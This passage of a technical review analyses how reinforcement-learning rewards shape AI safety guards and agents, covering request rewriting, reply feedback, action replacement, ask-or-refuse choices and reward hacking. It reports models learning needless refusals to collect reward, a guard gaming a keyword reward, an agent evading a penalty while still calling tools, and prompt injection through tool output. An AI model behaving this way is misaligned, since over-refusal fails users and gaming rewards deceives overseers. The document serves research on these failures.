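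In the jailbreak test, a different judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, assessed the main model's replies. By this measure, reinforcement learning did not help and made the two smaller guards slightly worse. The test covered 50 harmful requests, five kinds of attack and four main models, so the increase of 0.8 percentage points means eight more successes in 1,000 attempts. The 3B guard's average includes two larger changes in opposite directions. FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of the text, succeeded in 8% of attempts before reinforcement learning and in none afterwards. ReNeLLM, which nests a harmful request in an innocent-looking task, rose from 15% to 27%. A guard that rewards itself for finding a usable version of a request may be easier to fool with a harmful request wrapped in a legitimate task, though the 1.5B and 7B guards changed much less.

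GPT-4o rated rewrites on 200 borderline requests, and its ratings rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points after reinforcement learning. This test did not use WildGuard, so it is better evidence that reinforcement learning improved the rewriting itself. But the rating combines safety, relevance and usefulness, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another.

Rewriting ordinary requests brought little benefit. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, the 7B guard raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 36.1% to 41.3%, but after correcting for answer length, the rate hardly changed, from 36.9% to 36.5%. For the stronger DeepSeek-V3, the corrected rate fell from 66.3% to 62.5%. Shen and colleagues recommend that operators of large models rewrite only borderline requests. When the 7B guard rewrote only borderline harmful requests, its output was a fifth shorter than when it rewrote everything, but F1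 fell from 99.4 to 96.7. This is probably because rewriting everything had removed the harm from some requests that the guard had wrongly labelled harmless.

A guard can also rewrite without any reward for it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which judges a text by comparing how well a harmful and a harmless label each explain its words. The comparison shows which words make the text risky, and LLaDA-Guard then replaces them without further training. On average, it turned 60.7% of unsafe prompts into safe ones. That rate measures only safety, so a safe rewrite that lost the user's purpose would still count as a success.

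### Paying a second model for useful feedback

*The Alignment Waltz* presents WaltzRL, a system that leaves the request unchanged and revises the reply. In WaltzRL, a feedback model comments on a conversation model's drafts. Zhang and colleagues started both models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The feedback model writes its reasoning, a comment, and two marks, one for an unsafe draft and one for a needless refusal. If it marks neither fault, the user gets the draft. Otherwise, the conversation model sees the comment, but not the reasoning or the marks, and revises the draft.

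The conversation model gets a reward of 1 for a reply that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 for any other reply. A refusal therefore gets 1 only on a harmful prompt, while a safe partial answer gets 1 on any prompt unless the judge misclassifies it as a refusal.

The feedback model earns its main reward through the Dynamic Improvement Reward, the conversation model's reward after the feedback minus its reward before:

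improvement = reward of the revised reply − reward of the draft

The value is +1 if the comment turns a bad draft into a good reply, 0 if nothing changes and −1 if a good draft becomes bad. It is "dynamic" because the conversation model is also learning, so the same comment may bring more or less improvement later in training. The full reward is

0.65 × improvement × label + 0.25 × label + 0.1 × format

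where the label term is 1 only if both marks agree with the judge. Training has two stages. In stage 1 the conversation model stays fixed and the feedback model learns to mark drafts correctly. In stage 2 both models learn, and Zhang and colleagues remove the separate 0.25 for correct marks, because most drafts are good by then and the feedback model could learn to mark everything as fine.

| Draft | Feedback model's marks | Revised reply | Stage 1 reward | Stage 2 reward |
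|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Correct | Good | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bad | Correct | Still bad | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Bad | No fault marked | None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good | Correct | None | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Good | Fault marked wrongly | Good or bad | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The 0.65 penalty that the formula seems to give the feedback model for making a good draft worse never applies. A draft can only get worse if it was good and the feedback model marked it as faulty. Those marks are wrong, so the label term is 0 and the improvement term disappears. In stage 1 the feedback model still loses the 0.25 for correct marks when it causes a needless revision, but in stage 2 a needless revision doesn't reduce its reward.

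When Zhang and colleagues stopped multiplying the improvement by the label term, the feedback model still learned to write useful comments, but its marks became less accurate. This matters because the marks determine when to revise.

The feedback rates on hard OR-Bench prompts are consistent with this gap in the reward. After stage 1 alone, 29.9% of drafts received feedback, compared with 43.1% after both stages. Only 60.6% of the final feedback model's marks were correct. Some of the additional feedback was useful, since the over-refusal rate fell from 35.1% to 9.9%.

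### What the second model contributed

The results below are averages over three sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless ones.

| System | Unsafe replies (%) | Over-refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| The same with Llama Guard 4, which turns flagged replies into refusals | 9.0 | 29.8 |
| One model trained with the conversation reward | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| Two models without training | 13.4 | 12.7 |
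| Fixed comments based on the correct marks | 7.0 | 16.6 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

The rate of unsafe replies on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and the rate of over-refusals on OR-Bench fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Most of the reduction in over-refusals came from the conversation reward, since a single model trained with it averaged 8.6%. The second model mainly made the replies safer.

The wording of feedback matters. The fixed comments always identified the draft's fault correctly, telling the model either to avoid unsafe content or to stop refusing, but they still left more than twice as many over-refusals as WaltzRL. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a reason before it will write something that looks risky. In one example, the conversation model refused to discuss legitimate ways to disguise a source of income, and the feedback model replied that the topic could be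 discussed safely and outlined an answer. The feedback model sometimes wrote out an ideal reply for the conversation model to follow.

Rewarding improvement also reduced unsafe replies more than rewarding the quality of the revised reply. With WaltzRL, which rewards improvement, 3.7% of replies to harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 8.4% when the reward was for quality. The quality reward led to slightly less over-refusal, at 6.7%. However, it also rewards comments on drafts that were already good, so it gives the feedback model less information about which comments helped.

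The evidence has some of the same limits as that for IntentionReasoner. WildGuard supplied the reward and also judged the final tests. The training prompts came from WildJailbreak and OR-Bench, as did two of the five test sets. On FORTRESS, a benchmark not used in training, over-refusal of harmless prompts fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%, but unsafe replies to harmful prompts fell from 40.4% to 6.2%.

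Before training, the feedback model called for revisions far too often. On AlpacaEval, whose requests have nothing to do with safety, it did so in 42.6% of cases. Training reduced this to 6.7%. These revisions lowered the win rate from 26.8% to 24.1% before training, and from 26.7% to 26.0% afterwards. Training seems to have helped by making needless revisions rarer, not less damaging.

### Replacing an unsafe action

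Refusing is a poor fallback for a system that is already acting. A model steering a car towards an obstacle cannot avoid a crash by declining to answer. In the earlier decision rule, refusing a harmful request carries no penalty, but here it may carry as large a penalty as the worst action.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces such an action with a safer one. They define a failure margin, the distance to the nearest thing that must not happen. For a car it is the distance to an obstacle or the edge of the road, and for a shopping assistant it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The value of a situation is

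V = max over policies of (min over time of the failure margin)

V is 2 if, with the best possible steering, the closest the car comes to an obstacle is two metres, and it is negative if even the best steering ends in a collision. Training estimates the same quantity for each proposed action. ReGuard lets an action through if its estimate is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate.

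The guardrail therefore receives no penalty for intervening and, in this formula, no reward for finishing the task. It protects the user's purpose only by not intervening until it predicts a failure. Pandya and colleagues also left out the KL penalty because it could turn a negative estimate positive, and the estimate's sign determines whether the guardrail intervenes. To keep the text coherent, they restricted ReGuard to words that were likely under the original model.

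In a driving simulation, ReGuard, a model with one billion parameters, reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it controlled the car throughout. GPT-4o did so in 31.7% of runs without training for the task, and a guardrail with full access to the simulator's data did so in 85.2%. ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56% of the actions after which its own steering could not prevent a failure.

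Pandya and colleagues then compared ReGuard with a guard that only predicts whether the next action will cause a failure, and stops if so. That guard had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guard. Adding a recovery policy did not help much, because by the time the next action would cause a crash, it was often too late to steer away. A guard that replaces actions has to detect danger while a safe alternative still exists, so ReGuard learns detection and recovery together.

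The shopping test is less informative because ReGuard did no better than GPT-4o without any training. Both kept the cart within a $50 budget in seven of eight trials. ReGuard also depends on a simulator that reports failures reliably. Developers have such simulators for driving, but it would be much harder to build one that could show whether a reply about fireworks eventually led to an injury.

### Attaching advice to the request

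*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds an explanation to the request instead of rewriting the request or the reply. Its guard, GuardAdvisor, labels a request harmful or harmless and explains why. If the guard flags a concern, the system puts the explanation before the original request and gives both to the main model, which can then answer, partly answer or refuse according to its own content policy.

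During GuardAdvisor's reinforcement learning, a judge model gives a reward of 1 if the guard's label is correct and its explanation agrees with the label, and 0 otherwise. An earlier reward counted matching keywords, and the guard exploited it by labelling a request harmful while arguing that it was harmless. Neither reward depends on what the main model does with the advice, so GuardAdvisor gets the same reward for a correct explanation even if the main model ignores it. In WaltzRL, by contrast, the feedback model gets a higher reward if its comment improves the main model's response.

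The training data strongly affected how cautious the guard was. After learning from examples, it handled 97.8% of harmful requests correctly but only 69.0% of harmless ones. Huang and colleagues added harmless data from new sources to the reinforcement learning and balanced the categories, which raised the figure for harmless requests to 95.1% but lowered the figure for harmful ones to 86.0%. If a guard blocks requests, every harmless request it labels harmful is refused. If it only advises, the main model can still answer, so these mistakes should do less damage, but the model can also answer despite a correct warning.

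Huang and colleagues' main comparison of replies covers honesty and robustness to noisy text, and does not directly test over-refusal. The advice helped in that comparison, with judges preferring GPT-4o-mini's reply with advice in 68.8% of the honesty comparisons and the reply without it in 28.0%. For over-refusal, they present two worked cases, a creative request and a question about reproductive health. In both, the advice led the model to answer where a blocking guard would have refused.

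Advice also adds computing time, because the main model must process flagged requests twice. Total time rose by 2% to 3% when 0.1% of requests were harmful, and by 8% to 10% when 10% were harmful.

### Who bears the cost of a needless rewrite

| System | What changes | Cost of a needless change in training | Cost in use | What protects the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentionReasoner | The request | Lower utility if the answer gets worse, and lost points for excessive length | The user may get an answer to a different question | Scoring the answer against the original request, at half weight for borderline harmful ones |
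| WaltzRL | The draft reply | 0.25 in stage 1, nothing in stage 2 | The user waits for a second draft, which may be worse | The conversation model still sees the original request, with an instruction to answer only that |
| ReGuard | An agent's action | None | The task may take longer or fail | Leaving actions alone unless it predicts a failure |
| Guardian-as-an-Advisor | The text around the request | The whole reward of 1 | The operator pays for a second pass, and the main model may become too cautious | The original wording stays in the prompt |

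None of the four penalizes every rewrite the way c_w does in the earlier decision rule. IntentionReasoner comes closest to measuring whether a rewrite keeps the meaning, but its main model never sees the original wording and so can't notice a mistake. In WaltzRL and Guardian-as-an-Advisor, the main model still has the original request, so a poor comment can mislead it but doesn't hide what the user asked. However, WaltzRL's reward has no term for relevance, so a safe remark on a different subject would earn 1 as long as WildGuard did not classify it as a refusal.

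Needless changes are likely to outnumber useful ones in ordinary use because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and the rest resemble those in AlpacaEval. At WaltzRL's trigger rate of 6.7%, the feedback model would trigger about 660 revisions of replies to harmless requests and at most 100 of replies to harmful ones. GuardAdvisor's error rate on harmless requests would produce up to 490 mistaken or unsuitable assessments, compared with about 86 correct warnings. To reduce needless changes, a designer could add a small penalty for each rewrite or switch off rewriting for requests the guard labels harmless.

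## What changes when the model can use tools or ask before acting?

An agent is a model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a file system or an email account. It acts over many steps, and some of its actions cannot be undone. At each step it can proceed, ask the user to confirm, or refuse. The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent that stops at the sixth step leaves behind the effects of the first five, which refusing at the start would have avoided.

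The harm may also come from someone other than the user. In one test case of this attack, called prompt injection, a user asks an agent to analyse recent promotional campaigns, but a tool's output contains an attacker's instruction to fetch confidential supplier data. Refusing the whole task would fail an innocent user, so the agent should ignore the planted instruction and finish the analysis.

### Asking as a fourth action

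The earlier decision rule extends to questions. Suppose that asking costs c_a, and that the model answers users who say their purpose is harmless and refuses the rest. If a share ℓ of users with a harmful purpose lie, the expected reward is

ask: (1 − p)·h − p·ℓ·c_u − c_a

With the earlier example values and c_a = 0.1, asking is better than answering outright once the chance of harm exceeds 2.5%, provided users reply honestly. For the fireworks question at p = 0.40, asking has an expected reward of 0.50, compared with 0.16 for rewriting. Rewriting becomes the better choice for this question if more than about 21% of the harmful users lie. If they all lie, the model still gives them the unsafe answer after asking.

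Asking before acting is most useful against accidents and injected instructions, which are typical risks for agents. The owner of a file system has no reason to lie when an agent asks whether to delete a folder. Questions are less useful against deliberate misuse, because someone planning an attack can falsely claim to have a fireworks licence.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) also penalizes asking. It describes a controller that chooses between asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one, with a fixed penalty for each type of interaction. To train the controller, the researchers restart an agent from the same saved situation, try different actions and compare the outcomes.

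### A separate reward for each kind of threat

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) sorts both user requests and tools into benign, malicious and sensitive. A sensitive request is innocent in itself but calls for a risky action, such as permanently deleting files. The agent trains in a sandbox that runs its tool calls and returns the results. The reward is 1 for the right behaviour and 0 for anything else.

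| Situation | What earns 1 |
|---|---|
| Benign request, with a benign tool or a well-intentioned sensitive one | A well-formed tool call, without asking for confirmation |
| Malicious request | No tool call, and a clear refusal |
| Sensitive request | Asking first, then calling the tool after a "yes" or leaving it alone after a "no" |
| Malicious tool output | Alerting the user and asking first, then following the reply |

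The program multiplies this reward by a format score, so a reply with broken formatting always earns 0. The sandbox answers each request for confirmation with a random "yes" or "no", so the agent gets practice with both answers.

For malicious requests, Sha and colleagues found that when they penalised the tag that marks a tool call, the model left out the tag but still tried to call tools. They therefore trained a classifier to recognise refusals and made a clear refusal a second condition for the reward.

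A needless question loses as much reward as a dangerous action. Suppose a request has a 50% chance of being benign, a 40% chance of being sensitive and a 10% chance of being malicious. Calling the tool without asking earns 0.5 on average, asking first earns 0.4 and refusing earns 0.1. The agent therefore earns the most on average by calling the tool, even though there is a 50% chance that the request is sensitive or malicious. If asking about a benign request earned 0.9, asking would average 0.85 and be the best choice.

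The table compares models of two sizes before and after training on both kinds of threat. Sha and colleagues built the tests marked "own."

| Test | 7B, before and after (%) | 14B, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests handled correctly (own) | 0.9 → 99.9 | 5.6 → 99.2 |
| Sensitive requests handled correctly (own) | 0 → 97.3 | 0 → 86.2 |
| Risky requests handled correctly (ASB) | 15.3 → 50.1 | 31.9 → 43.5 |
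| Malicious tools handled correctly (own) | 0 → 92.5 | 0 → 94.6 |
| Successful injections (InjecAgent, lower is better) | 36.8 → 28.3 | 12.4 → 3.0 |
| Harmless tasks (own) | 56.0 → 92.5 | 75.0 → 94.6 |
| Harmless tool calls (BFCL) | 95.3 → 91.3 | 95.5 → 67.3 |
| Harmless tool calls (BFCL-Live) | 75.2 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 42.2 |

The gains are very large on the researchers' own tests and much smaller on the public ones. Sha and colleagues say that general performance does not fall significantly, but the 14B model lost 28 points on BFCL and 33 on BFCL-Live, which test whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. The reward may be partly responsible, because a well-formed call in response to a benign request earns the full point even if it calls the wrong function.

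Training against one kind of threat, from users or from tools, did not reliably protect against the other. After training on user threats alone, the 14B model handled 88.8% of the ASB requests correctly, but injections succeeded 51.4% of the time, up from 12.4%. Adding tool threats to the training cut that rate to 3.0%, but the model then handled 43.5% of the ASB requests correctly.

### Comparing whole trajectories

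Suppose one agent refuses to follow an injected instruction, and another follows it to a login page and stops just before entering a password. A reward based on the final outcome may score them equally, since neither gave the password away. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a judge that compares trajectories, the full records of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results.

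Their system, MOSAIC, has the agent plan, optionally write out a safety check, and then act or refuse. Refusal is a tool that ends the task and records a reason. For each task, the program samples four trajectories and GPT-4o compares them in pairs. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The total reward is

R = alignment (0 to 3) + format (0 to 2) − length penalty

The alignment term is the sum of a trajectory's results in comparisons with the other three. The length penalty starts when a turn exceeds 400 tokens and reaches 1 at 800, so an 800-token turn lowers the reward as much as losing one comparison.

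The comparisons show which trajectory is better but not by how much. If the judge ranks four trajectories clearly and they are equal in format and length, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The lowest-ranked trajectory gets −1.34 whether the model leaked a customer database or only opened an irrelevant file. The alignment scores also average 1.5 in every group, so the least bad of four unsafe trajectories still gets a positive advantage.

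In a published example, a user asks for a summary of research on sound-wave therapy. The agent that found and read a research file scored 2.5, an outright refusal scored 2, and two general answers from memory scored 1 and 0.5. The refusal outranked both answers from memory even though the judge was instructed that an agent should not refuse harmless tasks. In one training run, the judge preferred the trajectory shown first in about 60% of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues randomise the order, which removes the bias on average but leaves noise in individual rewards.

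They trained three models and tested them on tasks from other benchmarks.

| Model, before and after training | Harmful tasks refused (%) | Harmless tasks refused (%) | Successful injections in the prompt (%) | Successful injections in tool output (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 55 → 42 | 40 → 33 | 90 → 84 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 46 → 29 | 46 → 43 | 44 → 85 |
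| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 19 → 28 | 28 → 39 | 78 → 91 |

Agarwal and colleagues describe this as correcting each model's main weakness. Phi-4, which had refused far too much, became more useful but also easier to attack. Qwen3's large gain in completed tasks probably comes more from the length penalty than from the safety check, which the trained model wrote in only 0.1% of turns. Qwen3 had been getting stuck in endless reasoning, they say, and its average turn on harmless tasks fell from 1,172 tokens to 262.

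To isolate the effect of comparing trajectories, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that rated each trajectory separately as appropriate or inappropriate. This version refused 79% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the version trained on comparisons, and injections in the prompt succeeded in 51% of cases rather than 42%. It also refused fewer harmless tasks (10% rather than 15%) and completed more of them (89% rather than 84%), so some of the benefit of comparisons may come from making the model more cautious in general. Separate ratings on a finer scale might also have distinguished early refusals from late ones. None of these measures records the step at which the agent refused, so the evidence that comparisons teach early refusal is indirect.

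Without the safety check, Qwen2.5-7B refused fewer harmful tasks (59%), but injections in tool output succeeded only 24% of the time instead of 33%.

### What a question costs

MOSAIC's agent can stop to ask the user for clarification, but no term in its reward covers questions. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, include one in SAFE-PRO, a method for models that read images and text. These models hold conversations and don't use tools, but they face the same choice about when to ask. In the main example, a user sends a photo of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and says to follow the instructions on the labels. Using one product is fine, but mixing them releases toxic chlorine gas. SAFE-PRO asks whether the user intends to use one or both. The reward is

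R = 1.0·safety + 0.2·helpfulness − 0.3·over-refusal + 0.05·efficiency

Safety is 1 if the final answer is safe and 0 if not, over-refusal is 1 if the model refused a harmless request, and helpfulness lies between 0 and 1. The model can ask at most three questions. Efficiency is (3 − number of questions)/2, so each question lowers the reward by 0.025.

If a question would remove all risk, asking is worthwhile once the chance of an unsafe answer passes 2.5%. If efficiency had the same weight as safety, each question would carry a penalty of 0.5, and the model should ask only when the risk passed 50%. Cai and colleagues ran into this problem when they borrowed rewards from two earlier systems, CollabLLM and the one in *Reasoning While Asking* (2026), which aims to clear up ambiguous requests with few unnecessary turns. The efficiency term discouraged clarifying questions when the conversation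 was risky.

Even a small efficiency weight can matter under GRPO when the sampled replies differ only in the number of questions. The small lookup penalty in Wang and colleagues' work seems to have mattered in a similar way.

In early experiments, Cai and colleagues also gave safety and over-refusal about equal weights, and the model swung between over-refusal and unsafe compliance. With equal weights, refusing a harmless request earns nothing from these two terms, the same as an unsafe answer. If only safe answers earn helpfulness points, raising the over-refusal weight from 0.3 to 1 raises the chance of harm at which refusing becomes the better choice from 33% to 55%. That predicts more answering but not a swing. Harmful prompts may then push the model toward refusing in general about as strongly as harmless prompts push it toward answering, so the mix in each batch determines which way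 it moves. The published ablations include neither the equal weights nor the borrowed efficiency term, so both findings rest on the researchers' description.

They did test several other changes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Version | Unsafe outcomes when the user intends harm (%) | Questions per safely completed dialogue | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAFE-PRO | 15.8 | 0.62 | 19.7 |
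| No over-refusal penalty | 18.0 | 0.55 | 33.5 |
| No helpfulness term | 16.2 | 0.42 | 21.2 |
| Asks when uncertain, ignoring risk | 30.8 | 2.05 | 31.9 |
| Never asks | 38.5 | 0 | 35.2 |

The over-refusal penalty cut needless refusals without making the model less safe, probably because the model could ask a question instead of refusing. When it asks depends on a threshold as well as the reward. SAFE-PRO averages a measure of the model's uncertainty with an estimate of the risk, each between 0 and 1, and triggers a question when the average reaches 0.65. A model that is fully confident in a dangerous interpretation of a request scores at most 0.5, so it never asks.

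The simulated users in these tests also answer honestly. A user who plans to mix the cleaners says so when asked, which means ℓ = 0 in the formula above. The results therefore show how well questions prevent accidents, but not how well they would stop a user who lies.

### Learning the choice from examples

A developer can also use labelled examples instead of a reward to teach a model when to ask. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model this way. It reads each action an agent proposes, along with the task, the earlier steps and any notes on the user's preferences, and decides whether to execute the action, ask the user or refuse. Chen and colleagues chose supervised training over preference-based methods because there are only three labels and they considered their labels reliable.

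The researchers collected about half of the examples by running agents on real software, including a ticketing system and a medical records system, filled with invented data. They adapted the rest from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step using fourteen patterns. For example, an agent should run a read-only search, ask a question when a payment has no amount, and refuse to steal credentials. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

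An operator can adjust the guard without retraining it. If refusal is the most probable choice, the guard refuses. Otherwise it executes the action when

P(execute) / [P(execute) + P(ask)] ≥ τ

and asks when the ratio is lower. The threshold τ does the work that penalties do in a reward. If the probabilities are accurate, τ = 0.68 is the best setting for an operator who considers a missed question about twice as bad as a needless one, since 0.68/0.32 is about 2.1.

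At that setting, the guard chose correctly in 91.0% of cases. It asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. The same model scored 52.0% before training, and Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the models without this training, scored 72.7%. Part of the guard's lead comes from learning the labelling conventions during training, while the other models had to infer them from a prompt. Chen and colleagues picked the threshold using the test set, but a threshold chosen on separate data gave almost the same accuracy.

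On an email service left out of training, the guard's accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Its share of needless questions rose to 16.5%, so it was more cautious with unfamiliar tools. The guard also depends on accurate notes about the user. In a separate test of 100 cases, its accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the notes were outdated or contradicted each other.

Supervised training works here because people can label the right choice at each step. When they can judge only the outcome of a whole task, as in Agarwal and colleagues' comparisons, reinforcement learning can use that judgement without a label for every step.

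## How do models exploit these rewards?

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the measured reward, and this can go wrong in two ways. Under a wrong incentive, behaviour that the designer does not want earns the highest reward, so the model learns it. For example, a model may refuse the Python question because refusals earn more. With a judge error, the designer rewards the right behaviour, but the model learns to write replies that the judge mistakes for it. For example, a model may apologise, give the firing figures for the fireworks question anyway and still pass as safe.

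Designers fix a wrong incentive by changing the numbers in the reward, and a judge error by improving the judge. A more accurate refusal detector does not help if the reward for refusing is too high. In the earlier examples, IntentionReasoner's guard was following a wrong incentive when it copied requests, because copying was a safe way to collect the reward. Sha and colleagues' agent exploited a judge error when it tried to call tools without the tag that marks a tool call.

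### A reward that favours refusing

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a wrong incentive and measured how models responded to it. Their models read an image and a question, then answer or refuse. A large language model labelled each prompt benign, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference reply: an answer for benign prompts, a short refusal for risky ones, and an answer with a brief safety note for ambiguous ones. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, on mostly benign examples, then applied GRPO with one of three rewards.

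The simplest reward, R1, depends mainly on the label and on whether the reply contains one of eleven refusal phrases.

| Prompt label | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

Suppose the model cannot tell a set of risky and benign prompts apart, and a share p of them are risky. The expected rewards are

refuse: 3p − 1.5(1 − p) = 4.5p − 1.5

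answer: −3p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 4.5p

Answering a risky prompt earns 6 points less than refusing it, and refusing a benign prompt earns 3 points less than answering it. Refusing every prompt therefore earns more than answering every prompt when over a third of them are risky. Yao and colleagues describe their basic training set as 70% benign, but it contained 415 benign and 234 risky prompts, so 36% were risky. On that set, refusing every prompt would earn an average of 0.12 points per prompt, and answering every prompt would lose 0.12.

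Ambiguous prompts make refusing more attractive because, on these prompts, a refusal earns 1.5 points more than an answer whatever the image contains. The larger training set includes 260 ambiguous prompts. In that set, refusing everything would earn 0.72 on average, and answering everything would earn almost exactly 0.

R1 also subtracts 0.01 for each word, so the break-even point differs from the one the table alone implies. If an answer has 100 words and a refusal has 10, the answer loses 0.9 points more than the refusal, and refusing becomes the better action at p = 23% instead of 33%.

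GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the sizes of the penalties, as in the earlier two-action example, and moves the threshold from one third to one half. If 36% of prompts are risky and the model cannot tell the prompts apart, GRPO should then favour answering. In the larger set, however, refusing also earns a reward on ambiguous prompts. This raises the share of prompts that favour refusal to 56%, so GRPO should favour refusing.

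Dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies the length penalty. Suppose all eight sampled replies to a benign prompt are answers, with lengths from 60 to 130 words in steps of ten. Their rewards differ by at most 0.7, yet the shortest gets an advantage of +1.53 and the longest −1.53. In a group with four answers and four refusals, the choice between answering and refusing produces advantages of only about +1 and −1. R1 can therefore teach the model to give short, generic answers even where it does not teach it to refuse.

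### Checking the reply against a reference

The second reward, R2, gives 2 points for refusing a risky prompt and −2.5 for answering it, and −1.5 and +1 for refusing and answering a benign one. For ambiguous prompts it reverses the preference, with −0.2 for refusing and +0.5 for answering. R2 halves all these scores and adds a term for the share of the reference reply's words that also appear in the model's reply:

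keyword term = 3 × √(share of reference words covered)

The new action scores alone would leave the break-even point for risky and benign prompts almost unchanged, at 36%. The keyword term has a larger effect. If an answer to a benign question covers 36% of the reference words and a refusal covers 4%, the answer gains 1.8 points and the refusal gains 0.6. The term also offsets the length penalty, because a longer answer usually covers more reference words.

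A vague reply on the right topic can earn much of the keyword-matching reward. This reward depends on the square root of the share of reference words covered, so a reply that covers only a quarter of them earns half of the maximum. Common words also count as much as important ones.

R3 also checks whether the reply uses the image. A model had listed the visible objects and attributes in each training image, about 19 on average. R3 adds up to 0.75 points for naming items on the list and subtracts up to 1.6 points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. This invites a judge error, because a reply can earn the bonus by naming a knife and a chopping board without saying anything useful about them. An accurate explanation in different words loses points just as an invented detail would. For correct refusals of risky prompts, R3 reduces both the bonus and the penalty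 to 30% of their size.

### What the models learned

Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family, to judge the trained models' replies. They did not use it in training with R1, R2 or this version of R3. The hacking rate is the share of replies that it labels as reward hacking.

| Model size | R1 (%) | R2 (%) | R3 (%) | R2 with ambiguous prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
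| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 | 30.6 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 19.5 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

The judge's instructions for the hacking label list generic answers, needless refusals, short template refusals, replies that are safer but less helpful than the reference, and replies that aim to look safe. They do not list full answers to risky prompts, so the hacking rate mostly measures over-refusal and empty replies. Because R1 was deliberately designed to favour refusing, the 42.6% rate shows how strongly a small model follows such an incentive, but not how often hacking appears under a reward designed in good faith.

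R2 reduced the rate at every model size. The reversed scores for ambiguous prompts cannot explain the drop in the first two columns, because the training for those models included no ambiguous prompts. The break-even point for the other prompts also hardly moved, so the keyword term is the more likely cause. In the 2B model, the difference between R1 and R2 is about 55 of the 320 test prompts.

The evidence against R3 is weaker. R3 did worse than R2 at all four sizes, but by only 7 to 11 test prompts each time, and all the models were tested on the same prompts. Yao and colleagues attribute R3's results to unreliable keyword checks, and they support this explanation with a second experiment on questions about charts. In that experiment, a model judged whether the reply made real use of the image, and adding this check lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The task changed as well as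 the method of verification, although they present the comparison as changing only the method. Qwen3-VL-235B was also both the judge in training and the final evaluator, so the trained model may partly have learned that judge's preferences.

Hacking rates were higher when Yao and colleagues added ambiguous prompts to both the training and test sets. Under R1, the rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2B model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4B model. They attribute this to flaws in the reward near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Yet for the 2B model the rate rose almost as much under R2 (5.1 points) as under R1 (5.5 points), although R2 penalises refusing ambiguous prompts and R1 rewards it. Much of the rise may therefore come from harder test prompts.

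Larger models had lower hacking rates, but R1 still made many of their replies worse. The judge also compared each reply with the same model's reply before reinforcement learning and scored it from 0 to 10. Under R1, the 32B model scored lower than before on 54.9% of the prompts, although the judge labelled only 18.3% of its replies as hacking. The length penalty may explain part of this gap, since shorter answers can lose points for detail without counting as hacking. Under R2, the average score rose slightly at every size, but the 32B model still scored lower than before on 26.4% of the prompts.

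All the trained models come from one family, and related Qwen models assigned the labels, wrote the reference replies and judged the results. No human raters judged the replies, so it is unclear whether people would have called the same ones failures.

### The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate

A high hacking rate after training could mean that reinforcement learning taught the model to hack the reward, or that the model already did so. To distinguish between these, Yao and colleagues introduce the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate. They use the training reward to score replies from before and after reinforcement learning, keep the prompts on which the new reply scores higher, and calculate the hacking rate for those prompts alone.

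Suppose the judge labels 40 of 100 new replies as hacking. The training reward is higher than before on 60 of the prompts, and 30 of the new replies to those prompts are hacking. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is therefore 30/60, or 50%, compared with 40% overall and 25% on the remaining 40 prompts. Hacking is more common where the reward rose, which suggests that the reward is encouraging it.

Yao and colleagues found this pattern with the 2B and 32B models under both R1 and R2, and conclude that reinforcement learning creates failures. The measure doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't account for whether the reply before training was also a failure. If a model refused a benign question in 20 words before training and in 8 words afterwards, the length penalty alone would raise the reward, and the refusal would count as newly rewarded even though the model had already been refusing.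 The direct comparison of scores is better evidence of new harm. For the 2B model under R1, the average score fell by 0.98 points on the ten-point scale while the training reward kept rising.

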